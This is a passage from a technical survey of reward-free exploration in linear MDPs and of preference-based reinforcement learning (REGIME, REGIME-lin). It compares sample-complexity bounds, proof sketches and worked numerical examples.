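A learner in a linear MDP can prepare for every linear reward without an accurate transition model, because planning requires estimating only d numbers per step. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes are enough, regardless of the number of states and actions. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10¹¹ episodes. Later work has reduced the bound to 10⁸ for the same values.

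### Uncertainty as the only reward

The algorithm uses least-squares value iteration, which estimates values by regression, working backwards from the last step. Jin, Wang and colleagues had used it for a single reward that the learner observes as it explores.

At each step h, the learner computes Λ, which is the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs it visited at that step in earlier episodes. The exploration bonus is

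u(s,a) = min{ β √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), H },

where β is of order dH. The owners haven't set a reward yet, so the learner sets r = u/H. Dividing by H keeps this artificial reward between 0 and 1.

The learner also needs the average value of the next state. It already has a value function V for step h + 1, so it looks up V at every state that followed a past visit to step h, and fits these numbers with a linear function wᵀφ. The estimated value of an action is then

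Q(s,a) = min{ wᵀφ(s,a) + r(s,a) + u(s,a), H }.

The bonus serves both as the reward r that the learner pursues and as the term u, which compensates for regression errors so that, with high probability, Q is never too low. The value V(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over all actions. The robot spends one episode taking the actions with the highest Q, and then the learner repeats the calculation with the new data.

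When the owners reveal a linear reward, the learner repeats the calculation on the stored data, using their reward as r and a bonus based on the final Λ. It then returns the policy that takes the action with the highest Q. Some algorithms for learning from preferences reuse this exploration routine.

### Why the average bonus shrinks

Let Vₖ be the estimated value at the start of episode k. Since the estimates are never too low, Vₖ is at least the largest total of r that any policy can earn. Apart from random noise, Vₖ is also at most about three times the sum of the bonuses the robot encounters during the episode. The remaining step is to add up these bonuses.

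By the elliptical potential lemma, the values of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ at one step add up to order d over K episodes. Their square roots therefore add up to at most order √(dK). Multiplying by β and by the H steps gives

V₁ + … + V_K ≲ dH · H · √(dK) = √(d³H⁴K),

so the average of Vₖ is at most of order √(d³H⁴/K).

Λ only grows, so the bonus never increases from one episode to the next. Let B be the largest total of the final u/H that any policy can collect. B is no larger than the corresponding maximum in any earlier episode, so it is also at most of order √(d³H⁴/K).

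Once the owners reveal a reward, the planned value at every state and action exceeds the reward plus the true average of the next planned value by at most 2u. Adding up these excesses over an episode shows that the returned policy's value is within 2HB of the best, which is of order √(d³H⁶/K). This gap is below ε once K is of order d³H⁶/ε².

The guarantee covers every linear reward at once, because B doesn't depend on the owners' reward and the bound on the regression error holds for all the value functions that linear rewards can produce. However, dividing the bonus by H adds a factor of H² to the number of episodes, because the final error bound has to be multiplied by H to compensate.

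### When only the best values are linear

A weaker assumption is that only the optimal values are linear in the known features. Wang and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration may then need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, even if every action has a deterministic outcome and the number of features is only polynomial in H.

In their example, the robot chooses left or right at each junction of a tree of corridors. The tree has 2^(H−2) exits. One leads to a control room, and the rest lead to a dead end. The control room has two buttons, one of which opens the way to a charging station. Which exit leads to the control room and which button opens the way are both random.

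Each episode tests one exit, and a wrong exit reveals nothing about where the right one is. After 2ᴴ/100 episodes (about 10¹³ for H = 50), the robot has found the control room with probability at most 4%. The owners then announce a reward of 1/2 at the charging station, along with small rewards in the corridors. Even if the small rewards reveal the route, they don't depend on which button works, so a robot that has never seen the control room can only guess and picks the wrong button half the time.

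Wang and colleagues make the optimal values linear by assigning nearly perpendicular feature vectors to the choices in the tree. Exponentially many such vectors fit into a number of dimensions that is polynomial in H. The weight vector at each step is half the feature vector of the right choice, so the value is 1/2 for that choice and close to 0 for the others. The small corridor rewards make these exactly the optimal values. The tree isn't a linear MDP with these features, because its transitions lead to exponentially many states and so have exponentially large rank.

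The difficulty comes from hiding the reward. Wang and colleagues cite Wen and Van Roy (2013), who show that a learner that observes rewards needs only polynomially many episodes when transitions are deterministic and optimal values are linear. Wang and colleagues also prove that polynomially many samples are enough in the reward-free setting if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state. In the example, the learner could start in the control room and try both buttons.

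### Exploring with random rewards

Linear completeness, the condition under which RFOLIVE works, is one useful assumption between these two. It restricts the averages only of value functions built from the features. The inherent Bellman error measures the largest violation of this condition. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) points out that requiring this error to be zero is weaker than requiring a linear MDP.

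The usual exploration bonus can fail under the weaker condition because it contains a square root and so isn't linear in φ. Once the learner adds the bonus to a value function, the average of that function over next states may not be linear in φ either. *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2020) introduces FRANCIS, an algorithm that avoids this problem by exploring with random linear rewards.

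It explores one step at a time, starting with step 1. To explore step p, the learner draws a random vector ξ before each episode and sets the reward to ⟨φ,ξ⟩ at step p and 0 elsewhere. It draws ξ from a normal distribution with covariance σΛ⁻¹, so ξ tends to be longest in the directions with the least data. The data from earlier steps is already good enough to plan a policy for this reward. With at least some constant probability, that policy's average reward is at least as large as the greatest remaining uncertainty. The potential lemma again limits how long this uncertainty can stay large. The learner starts with a small σ to keep the rewards bounded, and doubles it as data accumulates.

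FRANCIS needs about d³H⁵/ε² episodes and only polynomial computing time, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to run RFOLIVE. But FRANCIS also assumes explorability, which means that for every direction in feature space, some policy has an average feature vector with a component of at least ν in that direction or its opposite. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem applies only when ε is below about ν/√d. With ν = 0.01 and d = 10, this limit is about 0.003, so a learner that would accept a larger error must still collect enough data to reach 0.003. The theorem also requires ε to be at least about dH times the inherent Bellman error.

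### Collecting less data from rare directions

In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduce the sample complexity's dependence on d in linear MDPs from d³ to d², without assuming explorability. They use the fact that errors matter less for feature vectors that policies rarely produce. If no policy produces a certain kind of feature vector with probability above p, an error of e there adds at most pe to the average error.

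At each step, the learner sorts feature vectors into groups so that no policy reaches group i with probability above 2^(1−i). The learner allows √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) to be as large as a constant times 2ⁱε in group i, so every group contributes about the same amount to the final error. The number of groups is only logarithmic.

For example, no policy reaches group 11 with probability above 1/1,024. The uncertainty in this group can be about a thousand times as large as in group 1, so it requires about a millionth as much data. But each visit may take about a thousand times as many episodes, so in the leading term group 11 requires about a thousandth as many episodes as group 1.

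The learner doesn't know the groups in advance, so it begins with all feature vectors in one set and rewards the robot for reaching any whose uncertainty is still high. After a planned number of episodes, the vectors that meet the tolerance form the first group. The learner then repeats this for the remaining vectors with a looser tolerance. Like EULER, the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm needs only about 1/p episodes to reach a target of probability p, so the episodes used to learn steering don't contribute to the leading term.

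The saved factor of d comes from exploring each step separately. The value function for step h + 1 is then based on different episodes from the data at step h, so the learner can use a β of order H√d instead of dH. The total is of order

d²H⁵/ε² + d^(9/2)H⁶/ε

episodes, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on δ. At d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is only 10⁹, but the other term is about 3 × 10¹¹, so this bound is larger than that of Wang and colleagues. It becomes the smaller of the two when ε is below about 0.03, ignoring constants.

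Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their procedure also handles nonlinear rewards if the learner can look up the reward of any state and action. This makes sense for a nonlinear reward that the owners choose without looking at the data, but it can't apply to every nonlinear reward at once. In the earlier junction example with M tiles, preparing for all nonlinear rewards takes about M/ε² episodes even though d is 2.

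### Why a known reward may be no easier

The title of the paper by Wagenmaker and colleagues refers to their lower bound. They prove that some linear MDPs require at least order d²H²/ε² episodes even when there is a single reward and the learner knows it from the start. Apart from powers of H, this matches their upper bound for all linear rewards.

The proof starts from a problem with a single decision. The robot chooses a vector φ of length 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2 + ⟨φ,θ⟩, where θ is an unknown vector whose d entries are each Δ or −Δ. The best choice succeeds with probability 1/2 + Δ√d. If Δ√d is a few times ε, the robot has to get most of the signs right. Testing one sign takes about 1/Δ² trials, which is d/ε² up to a constant, so testing all d signs takes about d²/ε². Combining several entries in one trial doesn't help, because each then contributes a weaker signal.

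Wagenmaker and colleagues turn this into a linear MDP by representing success as a transition to a good state. The learner knows the reward in that state but has to discover how to get there. As in the tabular lower bounds, the factor H² arises if the good state gives a reward at every remaining step.

In the tabular results, by contrast, preparing for every reward takes |S| times as many episodes as preparing for one. This gap appears because a tabular MDP is a relatively easy kind of linear MDP, with dimension d = |S|A. For 100 states and 10 actions, the episode counts without the factors of H and ε are as follows.

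| Class of MDPs | One known reward | Every reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | \|S\|A = 1,000 | \|S\|²A = 100,000 |
| Linear with d = \|S\|A | d² = 1,000,000 | d² = 1,000,000 |

In the hard linear example, all d unknown numbers affect the outcome of a single choice. Each is only about ε/√d in size, so the learner has to estimate each one very precisely. In a tabular MDP, every state-action pair has its own feature direction, and an error of about ε in each is tolerable when episodes are short. So "no harder" is a comparison between the worst linear MDPs for the two tasks. Hiding the reward can still make learning harder in particular linear MDPs, as it does in tabular ones.

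### The remaining factor of H

Wagenmaker and colleagues conjectured that the dependence on H could be improved in both their upper and lower bounds. Hu, Chen and Huang (2023) improved both in *Towards Minimax Optimal Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs*. They gave an efficient algorithm that needs about d²H⁴/ε² episodes and proved that at least order d²H³/ε² are necessary.

Their algorithm, LSVI-RFE, follows the same outline as that of Wang and colleagues, but the exploration reward is half the bonus instead of the bonus divided by H, which saves the factor of H² described above. The regression also gives less weight to transitions after which the estimated value varies a lot, which removes a factor of d. Hu and colleagues can do this only for the value functions used during exploration, because the learner doesn't yet have the owners' reward and so can't estimate how much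 the values under it vary.

A learner that observes the reward can do better. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that earns about d√(H³n) less total reward than the best policy over n episodes. Its average loss per episode therefore falls below ε after about d²H³/ε² episodes. The best known bound for hidden rewards is larger by a factor of H.

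In the tabular case, hiding the reward doesn't raise the power of H in the sample complexity. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled whether this also holds for linear MDPs. Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved a tight lower bound for tabular MDPs. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2023), in *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs*, avoid a polynomial dependence on H, but only for linear mixture MDPs.

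### Exploring with only H policies

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues may change its policy after every episode, which is impractical if a safety engineer has to approve each new policy before the robot can use it. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of healthcare, where a new policy may need extensive testing and ethical approval.

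*Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) shows that H deployments are enough. In each deployment, the robot collects a large batch of episodes, with the size fixed in advance, before the learner processes any of the results. The first batch explores step 1, the second explores step 2, and so on. The total is about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, plus lower-order terms.

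For this to work, a single exploration policy has to cover all the feature directions at its step. The policy can be a mixture that picks one of several policies at random for each episode. Qiao and Wang prove that for any set of policies that can together reach every direction, some mixture π₀ satisfies

E[ φᵀ M⁻¹ φ ] ≤ d, where M is the average of φφᵀ under π₀,

whichever policy in the set produces φ. Suppose d = 2 and one policy always produces (1,0) while another always produces (0,1). An equal mixture has M equal to half the identity, so φᵀM⁻¹φ is 2 for both. After n episodes with such a mixture, the average of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at most about d/n under every policy in the set.

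This result generalises G-optimal design, a method from statistics for choosing experiments that minimise the largest uncertainty. The original method lets the experimenter choose feature vectors directly, but here the learner chooses policies and has to use data from the earlier steps to estimate which feature vectors each policy would produce. It can't do this accurately for all possible policies, so Qiao and Wang construct a finite set that contains good exploration policies and a near-optimal policy for every linear reward. The logarithm of the set's size is of order d².

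The table leaves out logarithmic and lower-order terms, and uses d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1 for the numbers.

| Result | Extra condition | Episodes | Number | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | None | d³H⁶/ε² | 10¹¹ | Up to one per episode |
| Zanette and colleagues | Explorability | d³H⁵/ε² | 10¹⁰ | Up to one per episode |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | None | d²H⁵/ε² | 10⁹ | Up to one per episode |
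| Qiao and Wang | Explorability | d²H⁵/ε² | 10⁹ | H = 10 |
| Hu and colleagues | None | d²H⁴/ε² | 10⁸ | Up to one per episode |

The explorability condition is milder for Qiao and Wang than for Zanette and colleagues, because it affects only the lower-order terms. No algorithm that uses polynomially many episodes can succeed with substantially fewer than H deployments. But using fewer deployments takes more computation. With d = 10, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies is of order 100, so the learner can't check them one by one. Yin and colleagues note that algorithms with few policy changes are generally computationally inefficient, even in tabular MDPs.

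### Infinitely many features

A finite list of features may be too restrictive, for instance if the chance that the robot slips varies smoothly with its position and speed. Kernel methods allow infinitely many features. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are, and the learner can run its regression on these similarities instead of explicit feature vectors. The kernel's eigenvalues measure the importance of successive features, and the number of episodes needed depends on how fast they decrease.

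Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study kernels whose m-th eigenvalue shrinks like m^(−p) for some p above 1. Their algorithm needs about

H · (H³/ε)^(2 + 2/(p−1))

episodes. For large p, the exponent is close to 2, and H = 10 and ε = 0.1 give about 10⁹ episodes. For p = 3.5, the exponent is 2.8 and the number rises to about 10¹². For the widely used Matérn kernels, the dependence on ε matches a known lower bound for the case H = 1, so it can't be improved in general.

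An earlier kernel method used the exploration reward of Wang and colleagues, but its bound could be infinite when eigenvalues shrink this slowly. The method chose where to collect data using the random outcomes of earlier transitions, which made the error bounds much looser. Kayal and colleagues avoid this by exploring one step per episode and discarding the data from the other steps. At the chosen step, the learner picks the action with the greatest uncertainty, which depends on the state-action pairs it has tried there and not on where they led. Discarding the other data introduces the factor of H at the front of the formula. With a simulator that can start from any state, the learner can collect useful data at every step, and the factor disappears.

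Kayal and colleagues also tested the algorithms on small artificial problems with 10 steps, where the states and actions were each represented by 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Over 80 runs with each of three kernels, their method found better policies on average than the earlier method. A simpler method that always takes the most uncertain action and keeps all the data often did almost as well, although it has no comparable guarantee.

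## How does preference learning use the model oracle?

A learner can use an accurate transition model to predict where its actions lead, but the model doesn't include what people want. In preference learning, the learner gets that information from people's comparisons of trajectories. Zhan and colleagues defined the model oracle for REGIME, an algorithm that uses the model to work out in advance which comparisons would be informative.

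### Rewards and comparisons

REGIME assumes that the reward is linear in known features:

rₕ(s,a) = ⟨φₕ(s,a), θₕ⟩.

Here the feature vector φₕ(s,a) is a list of d numbers that the owners can compute, describing, for example, whether the robot is carrying post and how much noise it makes. The weight vector θₕ gives the unknown weight of each number at step h. Feature vectors have norm at most R, and weight vectors at most B.

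We stack the H feature vectors of a trajectory τ into one vector φ(τ) with Hd entries, and stack the weights into θ in the same way. The total reward of the trajectory is then ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩. The feature expectation φ(π) of a policy π is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories that π produces, so V(π) = ⟨φ(π), θ⟩.

These reward features are separate from the low-rank features that describe the transitions. The learner knows the reward features from the start, while the oracle has to learn the transition features. The two can have different dimensions. For example, people in a building with 20 zones may care about only three things. Let d be the dimension of the reward features and D that of the transition features. In a linear MDP, the reward and transition features are the same known vector. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards don't cover every case but call them a reasonable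 starting point.

People's answers follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Someone who compares τ¹ with τ⁰ prefers τ¹ with probability

σ(⟨φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), θ⟩), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two total rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. It is 73% if τ¹'s total is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the difference, so comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every trajectory's total reward. The learner doesn't need to know this constant, because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

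When one trajectory is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, and more labels reveal little about how much better it is. The constant κ measures this difficulty. It is the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the reward differences that can occur. For total rewards of at most r_max, Zhan and colleagues set κ = 2 + exp(2r_max) + exp(−2r_max), which is about 9.5 when r_max = 1. (For differences of at most r_max, the exact maximum has r_max in the exponents instead of 2r_max, which gives about 5.1.)

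### The algorithm

REGIME has seven steps:

1. The learner calls the model oracle with accuracy ε′ and failure probability δ/4, and receives a transition model P̂.
2. For any policy π, it can now compute φ̂(π), the feature expectation of π in a simulation that runs on P̂.
3. It starts with a matrix Σ̂ equal to λ times the identity. In each of N rounds, it finds the two policies for which x = φ̂(π¹) − φ̂(π⁰) has the largest value of xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x, stores the pair, and adds xxᵀ to Σ̂.
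4. The robot runs both policies of every stored pair once, which takes 2N episodes.
5. People say which trajectory they prefer in each of the N pairs.
6. The learner picks the weights θ̂ that make these answers most probable.
7. It returns the policy π̂ with the largest ⟨φ̂(π), θ̂⟩.

The robot moves only in steps 1 and 4, and people take part only in step 5. In the last step, the learner may replace P̂ with any efficient reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the learned reward. Wu and Sun (2023) note in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that the log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry–Luce model is concave. The weights are therefore easy to fit, because every local maximum is also a global maximum.

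Zhan and colleagues compare this order of work with how InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, was trained on human comparisons. Most of InstructGPT's labelling also didn't depend on the training that followed. But such systems lacked a rule for choosing trajectories with a guarantee that the labels would be enough.

### Choosing pairs in two dimensions

Suppose only the robot's final position matters and there are two features, one for ending in the post room and one for ending in the canteen. The learner has three policies. "Post" reaches the post room with probability 0.8, so its feature expectation is (0.8, 0). "Canteen" reaches the canteen with probability 0.6, which gives (0, 0.6), and "stay" keeps the robot where it is, which gives (0, 0). With λ = 1, the values of xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x change as follows.

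| Round | Post and canteen | Post and stay | Canteen and stay | Chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Post and canteen |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | Post and canteen |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.27 | Post and stay |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | Post and canteen |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Post and stay |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | Canteen and stay |

The learner begins with post and canteen because their feature expectations are furthest apart. Comparing these two policies gives information about only one combination of the weights, 0.8θ₁ − 0.6θ₂, which doesn't change if θ₁ rises by 0.3 and θ₂ by 0.4. The candidate weights may also be negative, so the learner can't tell from these comparisons whether either room is better than staying. After two rounds, the pair of post and stay has the larger value, and in round 6 the learner switches to canteen and stay.

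The learner can fill in the whole table before anyone has answered a question, because the calculation doesn't use labels. Zhan and colleagues liken the rule to active learning, in which a learner asks the questions it expects to be most informative. But the rule ignores how predictable each answer is, which also affects how informative the label is. If people overwhelmingly prefer the post room to the canteen, for example, a comparison of the two has an almost certain answer and so adds little information. The learner can't take this into account without knowing θ, so it treats all pairs alike in this respect, and the factor κ in the theorem allows for the least informative case.

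### Splitting the loss

Suppose at first that P̂ is exact, so that φ̂ = φ and Σ̂ is the covariance matrix Σ of the true feature expectations. Let π* be the best policy in Π for the true weights. Since π̂ is the best policy for θ̂, ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ̂⟩ is at most 0. Subtracting it can't make the loss smaller, so

V(π*) − V(π̂) = ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ⟩ ≤ ⟨φ(π*) − φ(π̂), θ − θ̂⟩.

An error in the weights therefore matters only if it affects the comparison between π* and π̂. Write x for φ(π*) − φ(π̂) and e for θ − θ̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

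V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) · √(eᵀΣe).

The factor with x is small if the chosen pairs cover the direction that separates π* from π̂. The factor with e is small if the estimated weights are accurate in the directions that the pairs cover.

The learner doesn't know π* when it chooses the pairs. But π* and π̂ were available in every round, and in each round the learner chose a pair with at least as large a value. Σ only grows, so the final value of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is no larger than the value of any chosen pair in its own round, and hence no larger than their average. By the elliptical potential lemma,

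xᵀΣ⁻¹x ≤ 2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)) / N.

The lemma requires λ to be at least the squared length of every difference vector. These vectors have length at most 2R√H, so the theorem assumes λ ≥ 4HR². The bound doesn't depend on the number of policies in Π, so Π can be infinite.

### What the labels contribute

To bound the other factor, Zhan and colleagues use a result by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) about maximum likelihood. Let Σ̃ be λ times the identity plus the sum of zzᵀ over the labelled pairs, where z = φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰) is the difference between the two trajectories that people actually saw. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant,

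eᵀΣ̃e ≤ κ²(Hd + log(1/δ)) + λHB².

The log-likelihood is concave, with its maximum at θ̂. Its gradient at the true weights is nonzero only because people's answers are partly random, and the size of this gradient, measured with Σ̃, is about √(Hd + log(1/δ)). The curvature in any direction is at least 1/κ times what the data would give if every label were equally informative. The distance from the true weights to θ̂ is therefore at most about κ times the size of the gradient. The term λHB² accounts for the identity matrix in Σ̃.

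Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper bound with κ in place of κ². Using it in REGIME's analysis would also replace κ² with κ in the number of labels.

Σ̃ differs from Σ because the learner chooses pairs by their average features, while people see individual trajectories. This does little harm because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so individual trajectories are on average at least as informative about e as their average features suggest. They can be less informative by chance, and allowing for this adds a term of order H³dB²R² log(N/δ) to eᵀΣe.

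Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) face the same mismatch in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, where the learner sees the total reward of each trajectory. They build the matrix from the observed trajectories and adapt the potential lemma so that they can use this matrix to measure each policy's average features. REGIME must choose all its pairs before the robot runs any, so its matrix can contain only averages.

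### Adding the model error

In reality the learner has only φ̂, which it computes with P̂. As shown earlier, the probabilities of being in each state at step h then differ from the true ones by at most hε′ in total. Each block of e has length at most 2B, so for every policy π,

|⟨φ̂(π) − φ(π), e⟩| ≤ BRH²ε′

(or, more exactly, BRH(H + 1)ε′). This error affects the loss in two ways. It distorts the values of π* and π̂, which adds at most 4BRH²ε′. It also distorts every one of the N vectors that the learner adds to Σ̂. These distortions accumulate, and Zhan and colleagues obtain

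√(eᵀΣ̂e) ≤ √2 · √(eᵀΣe) + 2√(2N) · BRH²ε′.

The last term grows with √N, but the coverage factor shrinks like 1/√N. Their product is about

4BR√(H⁵d log N) · ε′,

which hardly changes with N. Extra labels therefore can't make up for an inaccurate model, and the only remedy is a smaller ε′. With ε′ at most ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)), this part of the loss is at most 2ε/3.

The condition with √(H⁵d log N) is the one to use because the distortions of the N vectors accumulate. The paper's discussion after the theorem mentions a looser condition, ε′ ≤ ε/(6BRH²), which would be enough if they didn't accumulate.

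### The theorem

Suppose that λ ≥ 4HR² and that the number of labels is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

N = λκ²B²R²H⁴d²/ε²,

while the model error satisfies

ε′ ≤ ε/(6BR√(H⁵d log N)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, REGIME returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π. If Π contains all policies that choose actions based only on the current state and step, the best policy in Π is also the best overall.

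For H = d = 10, B = R = r_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the smallest permitted λ is 40, and N, the number of questions people must answer, is about 4 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Much of this number comes from one generous step in the proof. The bound on eᵀΣe is a sum of a term with κ² and a term with H²B²R², but Zhan and colleagues replace the sum with a product, which makes the final formula shorter. If we keep the sum, the same argument gives

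N of order H²d²(κ² + H²B²R²)/ε²,

or about 2 × 10⁸ at the same values, which is roughly 1,900 times smaller. Zhan and colleagues don't state this version. It is still far more than any robot's owners could collect, although the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

### The cost of exploration with RAFFLE

The theorem gives the number of labels needed, but the number of episodes needed to learn the model depends on the oracle. In a low-rank MDP, RAFFLE can serve as the oracle. Cheng and colleagues prove that it reaches a total variation error of ε after about H³D²A(D² + A)/ε² episodes. They assume a single fixed starting state, so RAFFLE automatically meets the oracle's requirement on the distribution of starting states.

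Neither paper combines the two results, but the substitution is simple. Replacing ε with ε′ multiplies the number of episodes by 36B²R²H⁵d log N, so the exploration takes on the order of

B²R²H⁸dD²A(D² + A)/ε²

episodes, up to constants and logarithms. With D = A = 10 and the other values as before, this is about 10¹⁶. The factor 36 log N raises it to about 10¹⁹, and the difference between total variation and ℓ1 distance adds another factor of 4. The 2N episodes for the labelled pairs are negligible in comparison. RAFFLE needed only about 10¹⁰ episodes for a model error of 0.1, but here ε′ has to be about three millionths.

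The factor d comes from the accumulated distortion of Σ̂. This factor also appears in the tabular case, where Zhan and colleagues use the exploration method of Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues as the oracle and report a sample complexity of |S|²Ad/ε² episodes, omitting the dependence on B, R and H.

A learner that uses RAFFLE can remove a factor of H², because RAFFLE's stopping rule also limits the error in the value of every reward that totals at most 1. The weights e define a reward, and if we split it into its positive and negative parts and divide each by 2BRH, each part totals at most 1. The error in ⟨φ̂(π), e⟩ is then of order BRH times RAFFLE's accuracy, rather than BRH² times. The required accuracy is therefore less strict by a factor of H, which reduces H⁸ to H⁶, a hundredfold reduction at the values above.

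### Why labels depend only on the reward features

The number of labels doesn't depend on |S|, A or D, because the algorithm uses people's answers only to estimate the Hd entries of θ. If the building gets a new wing, the robot may have to explore much longer, but people answer the same number of questions as long as they care about the same d features.

The saving therefore depends on using few features. If the owners want to allow a separate reward for every state-action pair, d is |S|A, and the number of labels grows with the square of the number of states.

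The trajectories can also be reused, because the pairs cover the differences between policies whatever θ is. Suppose the night porters want something different from the robot than the office staff do. They can label the same N pairs, and the learner can fit a second set of weights and compute a second policy without the robot collecting more data. Only the random variation in the answers has to be controlled again. Replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) gives a guarantee that covers M groups at once, but each group still has to give its own N labels. The porters' reward must also be linear in the features that the owners chose at the start.

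### The search for the best pair

The third step of REGIME takes most of the computing time, and nobody knows how to do it efficiently in general. Ordinary planning maximises a reward that is a sum over the steps of an episode, so the learner can work backwards from the last step. The quantity xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x isn't such a sum, because it contains products of what the robot does in different places and at different steps. Wu and Sun remark that it is unclear how to implement the search, since standard methods based on dynamic programming don't apply.

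A small example shows why finding the two most distant policies is hard. Suppose the robot starts on one of n tiles, chosen uniformly at random, and moves once, left or right. The i-th feature is 1 if it goes left from tile i, −1 if it goes right from tile i, and 0 if it started elsewhere. A policy without randomness is then a list of n signs, and its feature expectation is that list divided by n. For a linear reward, the learner can choose the better sign for each tile separately. The two most distant policies have opposite signs everywhere, so to find them the learner must maximise sᵀΣ̂⁻¹s over all lists of signs s. The best sign for one tile now depends on the signs for the others, and 50 tiles have about 10¹⁵ lists. For a general matrix, this problem includes the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them.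 Maximum cut is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable.

Efroni and colleagues had already met this obstacle in an algorithm that looks for the policy with the largest sum of estimated value and a bonus of this form. They classify that step as computationally hard even when the learner knows the transition probabilities, because it requires maximising a convex function. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues make the same point about preference learning, noting that convex maximisation is NP-hard in general. These results do not prove that every run of REGIME is hard, because the matrices that arise in a run are not arbitrary.

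Zhan and colleagues propose using gradient ascent to search for the best pair of policies. If both policies are neural networks, the learner can simulate them in P̂, estimate how xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x changes with the networks' parameters, and adjust the parameters to increase it. Each entry of φ̂(π) is the value of π when the reward is one feature at one step, so standard policy-gradient methods can estimate its derivative. But gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum, and the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best pair in every round.

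An approximate search is enough for a weaker guarantee. If every chosen pair reaches at least a fraction c of the largest possible xᵀΣ̂⁻¹x, the bound on the square of the coverage factor grows by a factor of at most 1/c, and so does the number of labels. The learner can always reach a fraction of 1/(Hd) if it can plan in P̂. It picks Hd directions that are perpendicular in the geometry of Σ̂⁻¹, and for each one plans the policy that goes furthest in that direction and the policy that goes furthest the opposite way. The best of these pairs reaches at least 1/(Hd) of the maximum, because the squared length of any vector is the sum of its squared components in the Hd directions. For H = d = 10, this takes 200 ordinary planning problems per round. The guarantee then needs 100 times as many labels and a model error that is 10 times smaller. None of these papers includes this variant, and the hundredfold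 increase in labels would cancel much of what REGIME is meant to save.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by choosing policies at random. In each round, their algorithm draws random reward weights that tend to be largest in directions with little data, as FRANCIS does in linear MDPs. It then solves an ordinary planning problem for these weights and compares a trajectory from the resulting policy with one from the previous round's policy. In the version for pure exploration, the draws depend on earlier trajectories but not on the labels, so people could in principle label all the comparisons at the end, as in REGIME. The bound on the number of comparisons is of order κd³/ε², ignoring horizon factors. It has one more factor of d than REGIME's bound and one fewer factor of κ.

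## How can preferences be learned in linear MDPs without the oracle?

REGIME uses the transition model P̂ only to compute the feature expectation φ̂(π) of each policy. Zhan and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, REGIME-lin, which estimates feature expectations in a linear MDP directly from stored trajectories, without building P̂. The choice of pairs, the labelling and the fitting of the weights are the same as in REGIME. Zhan and colleagues describe REGIME-lin as the first algorithm to learn from preferences in linear MDPs with a polynomial number of episodes that doesn't depend on |S|.

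### Feature expectations are values

The vector φ(π) has Hd entries, one for each step h and feature j. Each entry is the average of feature j at step h when the robot follows π. Now let r^(h,j) be an artificial reward that pays feature j, divided by R, at step h and pays nothing at other steps. The value of π under this reward is the same average divided by R, so

φ(π)₍h,j₎ = R · V(π; r^(h,j)).

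The artificial rewards are linear in φ, so a learner that can evaluate policies for linear rewards can compute all of φ(π) with Hd evaluations. For H = d = 10, this is 100 evaluations per policy, regardless of how many tiles the building has.

In the earlier junction example, H = 2 and d = 2. The robot goes left or right at step 1 and is on either a carpeted or a bare tile at step 2. Suppose going left leads to carpet with probability 0.7 and going right with probability 0.2.

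| Artificial reward | Pays 1 for | Always left | Always right | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r^(1,1) | Going left at step 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r^(1,2) | Going right at step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| r^(2,1) | Being on carpet at step 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
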